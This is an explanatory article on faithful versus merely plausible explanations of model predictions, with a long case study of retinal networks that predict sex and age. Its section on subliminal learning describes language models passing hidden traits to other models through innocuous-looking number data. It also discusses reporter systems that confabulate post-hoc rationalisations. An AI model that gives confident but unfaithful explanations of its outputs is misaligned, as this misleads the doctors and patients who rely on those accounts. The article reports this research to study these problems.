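# Honest explanation when a model relies on features no human has noticed

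## What would make an explanation of a prediction honest?

Training a machine-learning model adjusts its internal numbers, often millions of them, until its predictions fit a set of examples well. Nobody writes down the rule that results. Researchers in the field of explainable AI try to recover at least part of that rule, so that a doctor can learn why a scan came back positive or a bank customer can learn why a loan application failed.

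Some models predict well from properties of the input that no one had identified as informative. People usually explain predictions as if the reason will be something we already have a word for, but in these cases the person asking lacks the concept that a true answer would need. A false explanation can then sound more authoritative than the true one, which may seem odd or nearly empty.

Consider a model that takes a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye, and outputs "female, 93%". (Such models exist, although eye doctors had not noticed signs of sex in these photographs.) The patient asks why. Suppose, to have something definite to work with, that the output really depended on the angle at which small veins fork. The anatomy is made up. The system could reply in at least four ways:

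1. With a familiar anatomical reason that played no part: "The optic disc, the pale spot where the nerve leaves the eye, has a shape typical of women."
2. With a heat map, which is the same photograph under a coloured overlay, brightest where the pixels supposedly mattered most.
3. With a description of the pattern the model did use: "The small veins fork at wider angles than they do in most men."
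4. With "a pattern I cannot name".

The sentence about the optic disc and the sentence about the veins look equally good to the patient. Both describe anatomy confidently, but only the one about the veins is true of the model. A doctor may even find the false one more convincing, because the doctor knows about optic discs and has never measured how veins fork.

### Some terms

A *feature* is a property of the input that the output depends on, or the model's internal encoding of that property. An *unnoticed feature* is one that people had not previously identified as informative. Neural networks compute in layers, and an *activation* is the list of numbers a network computes at one layer for a given photograph. If the forking angle affects the output, the activations should contain some trace of it.

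To look for that trace, researchers train a *probe*, a simple classifier that takes activations as input and learns to distinguish, say, wide forks from narrow ones. The weights of a linear probe define a direction in the space of possible activations, and a direction that represents one idea is called a *concept vector*. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the output depends on it. For example, a retinal network might encode the patient's age without using it to predict sex. To test for dependence, researchers can use a *counterfactual*, a changed version of the input. They could narrow the forks in the photograph, leave everything else alone, and run the model again. If the output drops from "female, 93%" to "female, 55%", the prediction depended on the width of the forks.

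Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, point out that a supervised probe needs examples labelled with a human-specified concept. It can therefore find only what somebody thought to label, which excludes features no one has noticed. Unsupervised methods need no labels and find directions that are important to the model, but a person may not be able to interpret them.

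The 93% is the model's confidence about one photograph. The usual measure of its overall performance is the *AUC*, the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With an AUC of 0.97, a random woman's photograph would get a higher "female" score than a random man's 97 times in 100. Neither number identifies the feature the model used. If most of the women in the training set attended a clinic with a newer camera, the clinic would be a *confounder*, something linked to both the input and the label that makes them correlate without a direct connection. "Newer camera, so female" would be a *shortcut*, a rule that works on the data at hand through an association that may not hold elsewhere. A model could reach a high AUC with that shortcut without using any feature of the eye.

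### Faithful, plausible, honest

A *plausible* explanation is one that a human reader finds convincing. A *faithful* one correctly states what the output depended on. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that researchers repeatedly confused the two and that this was dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation describes the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be worse than none in that case, because it encourages the judge to rely on the prediction for reasons that played no part in producing it.

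Checking whether explanations help people does not show whether they are honest. Jacovi and Goldberg invented a system that illustrates this. It highlights random meaningful words in the text when its output is correct and random punctuation marks when its output is wrong. Users trust the highlighted words more than the punctuation, so they accept the right answers and doubt the wrong ones. Their performance improves, even though every highlight is false as an account of what the model used.

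People can't judge an explanation's faithfulness just by looking at it, because if they understood the model well enough to tell, they would hardly need the explanation. But they can treat the explanation as a claim and test it. A heat map implies that some parts of the input mattered more than others, so a tester can erase the bright parts and see whether the output changes. Jacovi and Goldberg expected no method to pass every such test and wanted faithfulness to be measured by degree rather than as a yes or no. However, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega showed in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) that accepted measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

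Honesty also involves a speaker and a listener. The *reporter* is the system, or part of a system, that states in words what a model has computed. It may be a separate text generator trained on explanations written by people, and Jacovi and Goldberg note that such training favours plausibility and does not guarantee faithfulness. Suppose that this generator receives only the photograph and the word "female", and produces the optic disc sentence because doctors' explanations often contain sentences like it. The sentence is a *confabulation*, a fluent, specific but untrue claim in an explanation. It is also a *post-hoc rationalisation*, a plausible reason that is given after a decision but did not produce it. The reporter need not be deceiving anyone. It had no access to the forks and gave the best account that its information supported, so it was sincere, in the thin sense that a machine can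 be, even though it was wrong.

People also change their behaviour for reasons they cannot report, as in the experiments that Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. In one, Zimbardo and colleagues gave volunteers painful electric shocks and asked them to sit through a second round, giving some a good reason and others little reason beyond curiosity. Those with the poor reason learned better and showed weaker skin responses the second time, as if the shocks hurt less, yet they did not report significantly less pain. In another, Bem and McConnell had people write essays against their own opinions. The writers' opinions shifted, but when asked what they had believed a week earlier, they reported their new opinions.

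Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people who explain themselves often consult a general theory of what causes what, rather than remembering the process. When the theory fits, the report is right more by luck than by insight. They also predicted that reports would be accurate when the real cause is salient and is a plausible cause of the response. An unnoticed feature is usually neither, so a reporter that works from general theories should fail most on such features. The human evidence is not settled. Ericsson and Simon (1984) defended verbal reports as a rich source of data, and *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend* treats this disagreement as typical of polarised views on introspection. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) called the legacy of Nisbett and Wilson's article mixed, because it was widely cited but no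 research programme continued it.

An explanation can also fail in the opposite way, by being accurate but misleading. Suppose the heat map correctly highlights the optic disc, where the pixels mattered because the veins fork at the disc's edge. An eye doctor sees the highlighted area and wrongly concludes that the model used the disc's shape. The map showed which pixels mattered but left the doctor to guess which feature the model had used. Bjøru and colleagues count strategically restricting an explanation's scope as a form of bias, and they add that a faithful explanation misleads just as much as a biased one if the reader misinterprets it. They also note a tendency to favour explanations that confirm what people already believe, since those feel easier to understand.

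An honest explanation has to be faithful in what it covers and tell the listener how much it covers. "A pattern I cannot name" can be an honest explanation, but it needs checking like the others. If the system could have added that the pattern lies along the small veins and vanishes when someone blurs the photograph, the answer leaves out useful information. If the output came from the camera shortcut, which can be named, the answer is false.

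### Why a feature goes unnoticed

How much an honest report can contain depends on why nobody had noticed the feature. Some features went unnoticed because nobody had measured them. The forking angle in the example would be one, since any clinic with image software could have measured it but none had a reason to. Once somebody measures it, the sentence about the veins becomes an ordinary medical statement, with a number and a normal range, that anyone can check against new patients.

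Other features are visible when displayed but hard to describe. The classic human case is telling male from female day-old chicks, which hatcheries want to separate at once. The main sign is a bump about the size of a pinhead. Professionals sort around 1,000 chicks an hour at over 98% accuracy. *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) reports their claim that in many cases they have no idea how they decide. Irving Biederman, a psychologist of perception, had puzzled over a published set of 18 photographs on and off for almost two decades without finding the difference.

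For *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, Biederman and Shiffrar (1987) asked Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, to circle the critical area in each of 18 photographs. The circles did roughly what a heat map does. Inside them, Biederman and Shiffrar found that the bump was convex in males and flat or concave in females. They explained this simple contrast on a single sheet, which took about a minute to read, and gave it to people who had never done the task. Those people's accuracy on the photographs rose from 60.5% to 84%, while a second group, which got no instructions, fell from 59.0% to 54.1% on the retest. Five professionals scored 72% on the same photographs, which mostly show rare and difficult types and don't allow a sexer to prod the chick for a better view.

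A rule can work without being the one the experts follow, so the novices' accuracy alone does not show that the instructions describe the experts' skill faithfully. The pattern of errors is better evidence, because the novices started to make the experts' mistakes. Across the photographs, the novices' scores correlated with the professionals' at .21 before the instructions and .82 afterwards, which is higher than the .57 between two random halves of the professionals themselves. These correlations are rough, since there were only five professionals and 18 photographs. Some of the professionals could also already describe males as "round" and females as "pointy", but none recalled seeing a simple diagram in training. Evidently, a feature can be visible to skilled people for decades before somebody looks for the contrast and describes it in a page of instructions.

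### Features too fine to see

People can't see the remaining features even when someone points them out. The best-known evidence is an experiment in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019). An adversarial example is an image with a change too small for people to see that makes a classifier mislabel it. Ilyas and colleagues argued that these changes carry real information about the classes, which classifiers learn because it helps them predict. Many researchers had previously regarded adversarial examples as aberrations.

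Their formal definition of a feature is broader than the one above. It includes any function f that turns an input x into a number, whether or not a model uses it. With labels y written as +1 or −1, a feature is useful if E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ for some positive ρ, meaning the number agrees with the label on average. It is robust if some agreement remains after the worst small change δ an opponent could make to the input, that is, if E[min over δ of y·f(x+δ)] ≥ γ for some positive γ. A useful feature is non-robust if it fails that test for every γ of zero or more. "Furriness" would be a robust feature, while non-robust features look like noise.

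To show that such noise can teach a classifier something, the team built a training set whose labels look wrong to people:

1. Take a photograph of, say, a dog, and choose a target class, say "cat".
2. Use an ordinary trained classifier to compute a tiny change to the pixels that moves its output to "cat".
3. File the altered photograph under "cat". To a person it is still a dog with the wrong label.
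4. Train a new classifier on these photographs only, and test it on untouched photographs with their proper labels.

The target class was random in one version, while in the other each class had a fixed target, such as cat for every dog. The table shows the share of ordinary test photographs that the new classifiers got right on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, and on a reduced version of the larger ImageNet collection.

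| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, fixed target class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The bottom row is the most striking. Under the fixed scheme, everything visible works against the classifier. It has seen thousands of images that look like dogs but are labelled "cat", so what it learned about ears and fur should make it more likely to call a real dog a cat. It still classified 43.7% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten classes. The random scheme gave higher accuracy, but its results are slightly weaker evidence because Gabriel Goh found that a little visible information leaks into its labels.

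Ilyas and colleagues concluded that as long as models rely on non-robust features, people can't expect an explanation to be both meaningful to humans and faithful to the model, and that methods for making explanations look sensible hide what the model is using. That seems right for descriptions in visual terms, but it is too strong if "meaningful" covers any true statement that people can use. For example, "The output depends on texture too fine for you to see, and it changes if you blur the photograph" is meaningful enough, and an auditor can check it.

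*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether non-robust features are useful outside ordinary training on labelled images. The researchers trained networks on these features with four methods, three of which need no labels, and measured how much of the accuracy available from raw images each network kept. In its worst result on CIFAR-10, the non-robust set kept a fraction of 0.307, compared with 0.791 for a set of robust features. They concluded that non-robust features resemble shortcuts specific to one way of training. This is a serious objection to the idea that these features capture something deep about cats and dogs, but a faithful explanation must still mention them because the classifier relied on them. Ilyas and colleagues also acknowledged that their theory is limited because some adversarial examples make no direct use of non-robust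 features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) treats these as a separate class of "adversarial bugs".

Medical images contain such features as well. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) repeated the random-label experiment on five medical collections. Classifiers that learned from imperceptible features alone reached 59.24% accuracy on tissue slides, where chance is 11%, and 81.62% on detecting pneumonia, where chance is 50%. One response would be to train models that avoid such features and are easier to explain. In the study, this lowered accuracy by 2 to 12 points on familiar data, but on most of the collections it raised accuracy by 8 to 33 points when the images were blurred, compressed or otherwise corrupted. The images were only 32 pixels a side and the corruptions were artificial, so these figures may not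 carry over to a clinic. The study also compared heat maps of a kidney scan before and after an invisible change to the scan. The map for the model that avoided imperceptible features stayed on relevant anatomy, while the map for the ordinary model shifted markedly and looked almost like noise. A faithful heat map for our retinal patient might be just as hard to use.

Imperceptible cues can also mislead a model on photographs that nobody has tampered with. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, found that on about 4 to 5% of ImageNet's validation photographs an ordinary classifier was wrong where a robustly trained one was right. Filtering out the finest detail corrected 31.8% of these errors for one standard network, though some of those corrections may be luck, since almost any small change to a set of misread photographs will fix a few. When Zhang and colleagues moved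 the fine detail from a misread photograph onto a different one, the classifier gave the same wrong answer only 0.17% of the time. The misleading cue worked only in combination with its original photograph. In such cases there is no separate pattern to show anybody, and the explanation "it saw this texture" would be false even if the texture were shown alongside it.

### Traits hidden in numbers

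Text can carry imperceptible signals too. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described *subliminal learning*, in which one language model picks up a trait from another through data that seem unrelated to the trait. In a typical experiment, they instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then have it continue lists of random-looking numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything other than numbers and use the rest to fine-tune a "student", a copy of the same original model without the instruction. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it often answers "cat".

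The numbers are training data, not part of the question, so strictly they are not a feature of the input. They matter here because they make the cause of the student's preference different from any reason it might give. If the student said it preferred cats because they are charming, that would be a post-hoc rationalisation. A direct question may not even reveal the preference. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) reports that many students name "Qwen", the model's own name, as their favourite animal but mention the teacher's animal in everyday answers.

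Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attributed it to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular fine-tuning shortcut that restricts each update to a few directions (the "rank"). They saw the effect peak at middling ranks and disappear under full fine-tuning, which can change every weight freely. They also found it very sensitive to context. One student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers under the system prompt it had trained with, but in 0.9% under a different one. Feng and colleagues responded to the LoRA claim by tuning the learning rate separately for each rank. The peak disappeared, and the most restricted students showed the strongest effect. After training on 25,800 number sequences, a rank-1 student named cat 87% of the time and a fully fine-tuned one 3%. With 500,000 sequences, full fine-tuning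 also passed on the preference strongly. So the effect is not an artifact of LoRA, but it depends heavily on how people train the student.

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), Blank, Bhatia and colleagues traced most of the subliminal learning effect to a single direction in activation space, in effect a concept vector for the trait. Removing it from the teacher stopped almost all of the transfer to the student, and resetting it in the trained student eliminated more than half of the trait's expression. Different models encode ideas along different directions, which would explain why the effect shows up most consistently between copies of one model, as *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes.

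The numbers can be partly understood too. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) counted how often each number came first in the teacher's answers, then drew new sequences at random from those counts. In small models, these sequences kept 40 to 92% of the effect. To that extent, counting could detect a signal that no reader would spot, but nobody had measured it before. The signal is easier to detect in phantom transfer, a related effect in which the teacher answers ordinary questions and filters remove any mention of its preference. Feng and colleagues report that human readers and language models can often pick out the leftover cues.

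Even when a reader can't find a trait in the training data, it may be detectable in the student model. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identified acquired traits by comparing the changes that fine-tuning made to the student's weights with directions that represent words in the original model. This method did not require looking at the training data.

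## What do retinal models see that doctors had not noticed?

The forking veins in the earlier example are fictional, but researchers have met the same puzzle in practice. *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2017) showed that a neural network could tell men's retinas from women's, though doctors had examined retinas since the mid-1800s without noticing a difference. The team, most of whom worked at Google, wanted to estimate the risk of heart disease from fundus photographs, which are pictures of the back of the eye. Sex was only one of several risk factors that they trained networks to predict.

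The training photographs came from 284,335 patients. Some were in UK Biobank, a health study of British volunteers, and the rest were in EyePACS, an American service that screens people with diabetes for eye disease. On new patients from either source, the AUC for predicting sex was 0.97. In UK Biobank, the age estimates were off by 3.26 years on average, compared with 7.06 years when guessing the average age for everybody. But the estimates of body mass index were hardly better than guessing the average (off by 3.29 units instead of 3.62).

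The team made heat maps to find out which parts of the eye mattered for each prediction, and gave three ophthalmologists 100 maps per prediction, shuffled and unlabelled. For sex, the doctors agreed that the map highlighted the optic disc in 78% of cases and the blood vessels in 71%. For age, the figures were 33% for the disc and 95% for the vessels.

As with the heat map in the earlier example, this identifies a region, not a feature, and the disc and the vessels are the most conspicuous things in the photograph anyway. Poplin and colleagues' maps also came from separate, smaller networks, which were less powerful than the ones that scored 0.97. Networks trained on the same photographs may well rely on the same features, but that has to be shown. Some later accounts don't mention that the maps came from different networks. *Cardiovascular Disease Risk Assessment from Retinal Fundus Images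 Using a CSP-ConvNext Model* (2026) presents the maps as a demonstration that deep-learning models focus mainly on the vessels and the disc, although it adds that heat maps alone are not enough for clinical decisions.

### Other networks and other eyes

Some people suspected a trivial cause. In *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, a letter named after the paper it answered, Dieck, Ibarra et al. (2020) reported that their colleagues' guesses ranged from the thickness of the optic nerve to traces of mascara. The researchers complained that the Google team had not shared its model, so they trained their own on UK Biobank data. It identified sex correctly 82.9% of the time, which would correspond to an AUC of about 0.9.

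Groups elsewhere came closer to the original figure. Gerrits, Elen and colleagues (2020), in *Age and sex affect deep learning prediction of cardiometabolic risk factors*, had only 3,000 participants, all from a health study in Qatar, but they averaged the network's output over four photographs of each person and reached 0.97. Kim, Noh and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of Hypertension, Diabetes, and Smoking on Age and Sex Prediction*, got above 0.96 with photographs from a hospital near Seoul. (An AUC of 0.97 does not mean 97% accuracy, though several later papers quote it that way. The network in Qatar had that AUC and classified 93% of people correctly.)

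In *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, the clinicians Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021) uploaded UK Biobank photographs to a Google service that designs and trains a network automatically. They wrote no code, and the network scored 0.93. *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*, by Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021), reports the lowest figure. It used whatever photographs a Swiss eye clinic had on file, including bad ones, unusual views and eyes with every kind of disease.

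| Study | Whose eyes | Sex (AUC) | Age (average error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poplin and colleagues | British volunteers; Americans screened for diabetic eye disease | 0.97 in both | 3.3 and 3.4 years |
| Gerrits and colleagues | Volunteers in Qatar | 0.97 | 2.8 years |
| Kim and colleagues | People without diabetes, hypertension or a smoking history, near Seoul | above 0.96 | 3.1 years |
| Korot and colleagues | British volunteers | 0.93 | – |
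| Munk and colleagues | Patients of a Swiss eye clinic | 0.80 | 6.3 years |

Researchers on three continents have found the signal, so it is real in the statistical sense. We can learn more about what it might be from where the networks fail. When Korot and colleagues tested their network on 252 photographs from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, accuracy fell from 86.5% to 78.6%. Most of the fall came from patients with disease at the fovea, the small pit at the centre of vision. The network was right for 85.4% of eyes without such disease and 69.4% of eyes with it. Korot and colleagues took this as a sign that the fovea matters for the prediction. It may, but an eye with a damaged fovea often has other damage too, and any of it could cause the errors.

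Munk and colleagues sorted 260 predictions by whether the disc and the macula (the area around the fovea) were visible in the photograph. The network was right 145 times out of 206 when they were visible, but only 25 times out of 54 when they were not, which is no better than chance.

Korot and colleagues also ran their network on 714 photographs that specialists had rejected because the disc, macula or main vessels were not clear enough, and it still got 77.0% of them right. This complicates the evidence about where the signal is, but the two results may be compatible. The Swiss collection included views that leave the disc out of the frame, whereas a rejected UK Biobank photograph may show a blurred disc in its usual place. If so, at least part of the signal survives the blur that led specialists to reject the photographs, and is more likely to be something coarse, such as brightness or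 colour, than the fine branching of vessels.

### Measuring the eyes by hand

Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, measured eyes directly instead of studying the networks. They photographed one eye of each of 112 young Japanese volunteers and took 39 measurements, including the angles of the main arteries and veins, how oval the disc is, and how red, green and blue the retina is at eight spots around the disc. A regression, here a formula that weights the measurements and adds them up, separated men from women with an AUC of 0.78. Men's retinas were redder, and in women the main upper artery ran closer to the macula.

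In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) objected that testing about 40 measurements on one set of eyes, without correcting for the number of tests, invites false positives. With 39 tests at the usual threshold of 0.05, chance alone should produce about two. Yamashita and colleagues found 25 significant results, although many of these overlap because neighbouring spots have similar colours. A strict correction would divide the threshold by 39, to about 0.0013. Ten of the colour measurements would still pass, but none of the vessel angles would, nor would the shape of the disc.

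The same group later repeated the exercise with 42 measurements on 1,653 people over 40 from the island of Kumejima. They found the same differences in vessels and disc shape, which partly answers the objection, and the AUC rose to 0.80. In *Relationship between fundus sex index obtained using color fundus parameters*, Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2024) then named the formula's output the fundus sex index, which runs from 0 for a masculine retina to 1 for a feminine one, and examined what it correlates with. Among men and women separately, it had almost no correlation with height (0.01 and −0.04) and only a weak one with the length of the eyeball (−0.12 and −0.13). They wrote that it was unclear what the values represent, even though every measurement in the formula has a name and a unit.

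The explanations for these features also deserve some caution. Yamashita and colleagues wrote that male retinas look redder because men have a thinner choroid, a layer of blood vessels behind the retina, so its large vessels show through. Munk and colleagues, discussing why their own networks worked, wrote that the choroid is significantly thicker in men. Both cited earlier studies. The two claims can't both be right as general statements, but either would satisfy a reader who hadn't seen the other.

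Dieck and colleagues instead started from their network, covering part of a photograph with a grey square and measuring how much the output changed. They repeated this for every position. This is a crude counterfactual test of what the output depends on, unlike an ordinary heat map. In 120 photographs, covering the area around the disc had a strong effect in 80% of cases, and covering the centre of the macula had one in about 50%.

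Dieck and colleagues then tried to work out what was special about those places. They drew boxes around the disc and the fovea in 15,000 photographs, but the sizes and positions of the boxes did not separate the sexes. They also tested whether the network relied on a genetic difference. In women, each cell switches off one of its two X chromosomes, which produces a patchwork that might be visible in the retina. People with Turner syndrome have a single X, so they lack this patchwork. If the network relied on it, it should have classified their eyes as male, but it classified 33 of 36 as female, and the researchers dropped the idea. This was a good test because the result could have supported or contradicted the idea, and because it examined what the network relied on, not only how eyes differ.

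The researchers looked through hundreds of photographs that the network had classified correctly and confidently. They noticed the angles between the vessels leaving the disc, and found that these correlated with sex. They then put a tutorial and a quiz online. The 210 people who finished it practised on 50 photographs with feedback, then averaged 54% correct on 50 more, with the best players scoring around 70%. The photographs that people classified with confidence did not significantly match those that the network classified with confidence.

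Dieck and colleagues found no difference in colour, probably because they had evened out the colours before training. The network's predictions for raw and adjusted photographs overlapped little. Anyone explaining such a model therefore has to say how the photographs were prepared, since a cue that matters in one version may be missing from the other.

Another approach is to build a network that is easier to explain from the start. Ilanchezian and colleagues (2021) used a design called BagNet, which scores small patches of the photograph separately and adds up the scores. A map of the scores is therefore part of the network's own calculation and doesn't come from another model. According to Delavari and colleagues, the disc supplied most of the evidence for "male" and the macula most of the evidence for "female". However, Ilanchezian and colleagues wrote that the specific features inside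 those areas had yet to be found.

### Fourteen hypotheses

Delavari and colleagues, at the University of British Columbia, made the most systematic attempt to get from heat maps to a feature that a doctor could use. They treated the maps as a source of hypotheses to test on images of new eyes, rather than as explanations. Whether the maps are faithful then matters much less, because an unfaithful map only produces a wrong hypothesis.

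1. They trained a network on 3,306 photographs of healthy eyes. Its AUC on unseen photographs was 0.66 for a public collection from various hospitals and 0.73 for one from Vancouver. A network trained on shuffled labels did no better than guessing.
2. They studied two kinds of picture. The heat maps highlighted the disc and vessels, as usual. The other technique altered a photograph little by little to push the network's output towards "male" or "female". In the "male" versions, thick tubes resembling vessels appeared and the disc became sharper, while in the "female" versions the disc faded. From these impressions they wrote down 14 specific hypotheses, for example that men's vessels have more branches.
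3. They measured all 14 on 100 new photographs. Nine showed a significant difference in the expected direction.
4. They measured those nine on another 400 photographs, this time correcting for the number of tests. Five held up.

The table gives the size of each surviving difference. An effect size of 1 means that the averages for men and women are one standard deviation apart. The last column converts each effect size into a number comparable with an AUC, assuming that the measurements follow bell curves of equal width.

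| Difference | Effect size, 100 photographs | Effect size, 400 photographs | Pairs of one man and one woman sorted correctly by this alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men have more branching points in the vessels | 0.98 | 0.30 | 58% |
| Men have more vessel branches | 1.07 | 0.27 | 58% |
| The ring around the disc is darker in men | 0.35 | 0.24 | 57% |
| Men's vessels have a greater total length | 0.79 | 0.21 | 56% |
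| Vessels cover more of the upper quarter on the temple side in men | 0.61 | 0.19 | 55% |

The effects shrank a lot between the two rounds. That is normal when researchers pick the largest differences from a small sample, because part of their size is luck. The effect size for disc area, which had looked like one of the better candidates, fell from 0.71 to 0.12. For the size of the vessel-free zone at the fovea, it fell from 0.55 to 0.02.

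The evidence is also weak for some of the features that remained significant after correction. Total length and coverage only just passed, with corrected P-values of 0.045 and 0.048. The 500 photographs in the two rounds came from 367 patients, so some pairs of eyes belonged to the same person, and tests that treat every photograph as independent will make the results look slightly more certain than they are. The dark ring around the disc has the best outside support. Yamashita and colleagues had made much the same observation in Japanese men, finding less green and blue light there.

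A short training session helped doctors tell men's eyes from women's in retinal photographs. Twenty-six ophthalmologists looked at 100 pairs of photographs, each showing one man's eye and one woman's, and tried to pick the man's. They got 51.6% right, about what guessing would give. After about 15 minutes of training, with a short presentation on the new features and 50 practice pairs with feedback, they got 65.9% right. Thirty-one people with no experience of retinas improved from 52.0% to 66.2%, so the doctors' years of looking at retinas gave them no advantage. Delavari and colleagues compared this to sorting chicks by sex, where finding the rule was harder than applying it.

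### How much is still missing

The AUC measures how often a network would correctly choose the man's eye from a pair, which is the same task the doctors did. A network with an AUC of 0.97 gets 97 pairs in 100 right, while the trained ophthalmologists got 66 and guessing would get 50. The doctors therefore covered about 16 of the 47 points between guessing and the best networks. By this count, most of the networks' advantage over guessing remains unexplained.

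Comparing the ophthalmologists with the 0.97 result is not quite fair, because the network that supplied their hypotheses also scored far below that. Poplin and colleagues had about 540 times as many photographs, and the small network in Vancouver may never have learned whatever their networks relied on beyond the obvious features. If so, its heat maps could not have revealed it. Delavari and colleagues pointed out that the ophthalmologists ended up about level with the Vancouver network, and considered this consistent with the ophthalmologists having learned everything that network had learned.

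As with the novices who learned to sex chicks, the score alone is weak evidence for that. If the five measurements were independent, the best combination of them would sort about 65% of pairs, but four of them describe the same vessels, so the true figure is probably lower. The ophthalmologists may therefore have learned something beyond these measurements from the practice pairs, though nobody knows whether the network used it.

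There is a more basic problem. A difference between male and female eyes does not show that a model relies on it. Delavari and colleagues ran the last two rounds of tests on eyes, with rulers and statistics, and the network played no part in them. They themselves made this criticism of Yamashita and colleagues, whose measurements came from clinical knowledge, and it applies to their own five features in a milder form. The network's pictures suggested the features, but nobody tested them with a counterfactual, such as a photograph with only the branching changed. (Researchers have since built image generators that vary one attribute at a time, which come closer to such a test.)

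The formula from Kumejima scores better, getting 20 pairs in 100 wrong, so it covers 30 of the 47 points. But 36 of its 42 measurements are colours, and the networks seem able to do without much of the colour. Before training, Kim and colleagues rescaled the red, green and blue of every photograph to the same average and spread, and their network still scored above 0.96. Rescaling removes the overall tint, so the network could not have relied on a general redness, though it could still have used the ring around the disc because differences between parts of the retina remain.

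A truthful system could tell the patient who asked about "female, 93%" that covering the disc changes the output more than covering most other places, if somebody has checked this for the model in question. It could add that women's retinas have slightly fewer vessel branches on average. But saying "because your vessels have fewer branches" would go beyond the evidence. That explanation might be true, but at present it is only plausible, even though it cites a real finding.

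### Age

Predicting age from the retina is less surprising than predicting sex, since we expect eyes to change over a lifetime. *Deep Learning Algorithms for Screening and Diagnosis of Systemic Diseases* (2023), a review, found average errors between 2.43 and 6.33 years across studies. But knowing that eyes age does not tell us which changes a network relies on, and these studies again mostly identify regions of the retina rather than specific changes.

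Kim and colleagues found that their network's age predictions were off by 2.60 years for people aged 30 to 59 and by 4.96 years for people aged 60 and over. They suggested that the visible ageing of the retina levels off at about 60, but older eyes may instead differ more from one another. They also found that predicted and actual ages matched less closely in people with hypertension (R² fell from 0.92 to 0.75), and concluded that ageing and vessel damage affect the retina differently. This conclusion looks weaker, because R² compares the errors with the spread of ages in the group, and the people with hypertension were much closer together in age. Even if the errors had stayed the same size, R² would have dropped to about 0.79.

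Gerrits and colleagues tested whether their network's predictions of other traits were really based on age or sex. The network seemed to estimate testosterone from a retinal photograph, with an R² of 0.54. When they trained it on women only, this fell to 0.03, and on men only to 0.04. Training on a random half of the data gave 0.48, so the smaller samples did not explain the drop, and the network had been recognising men rather than detecting testosterone itself. Someone who saw only the overall score might have started looking for a sign of the hormone in the retina, and it would have been false to tell a person that their testosterone level showed there. Age predictions remained accurate within each sex, with an R² of 0.89 in women and 0.86 in men, so the network was not using sex to estimate age.

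Munk and colleagues got better results from optical coherence tomography, which records the retina's layers in cross-section, than from photographs. With a full set of scans, the average error for age was 4.5 years, compared with 6.3 for photographs. The AUC for sex was 0.90, rising to 0.95 in healthy eyes. The heat maps for the scans highlighted the choroid, and many of the wrong predictions came from eyes where the choroid was damaged or invisible. Photographs show the choroid only indirectly, so the scans may contain features that photographs don't.

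### Studies from 2025 and 2026

The Vancouver group has since studied people with diabetic retinopathy, in which diabetes damages the small vessels of the retina. For *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (2025), Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues selected 2,967 photographs so that the men and women were similar in age, ethnicity, blood sugar and severity of disease. They trained two networks, which scored 0.72 and 0.75. The heat maps concentrated on the macula in women and on the disc and outer vessels in men.

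Since the group's earlier maps of healthy eyes had looked alike for both sexes, they hypothesized that the disease itself may take different forms, with women more prone to swelling at the macula and men to the growth of abnormal new vessels. They wrote that the specific features remain unclear. The pattern may instead come from how networks separate the sexes in general, because the BagNet study had already reported the same split, macula for women and disc for men, in work that was not about diabetic eyes. The careful matching does not resolve this, because it rules out differences in age or severity as the explanation but does not identify which features inside the highlighted area matter.

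Models can also predict sex and age from images of the front of the eye. Balal, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the capability of deep learning models to predict age*, used three kinds of image from patients at Moorfields. The error for age was between 5.1 and 6.2 years. For sex, the AUC was 0.73 with cross-sectional scans, 0.81 with ordinary photographs of the outside of the eye, and 0.88 with pictures of rings of light reflected in the cornea. Balal and colleagues noted that the latter two also show the upper eyelid and the vessels at the edge of the cornea, which might explain their better results. Dieck and colleagues were joking when they mentioned mascara in connection with the retina, but someone should check whether it affects predictions from images that include the eyelid.

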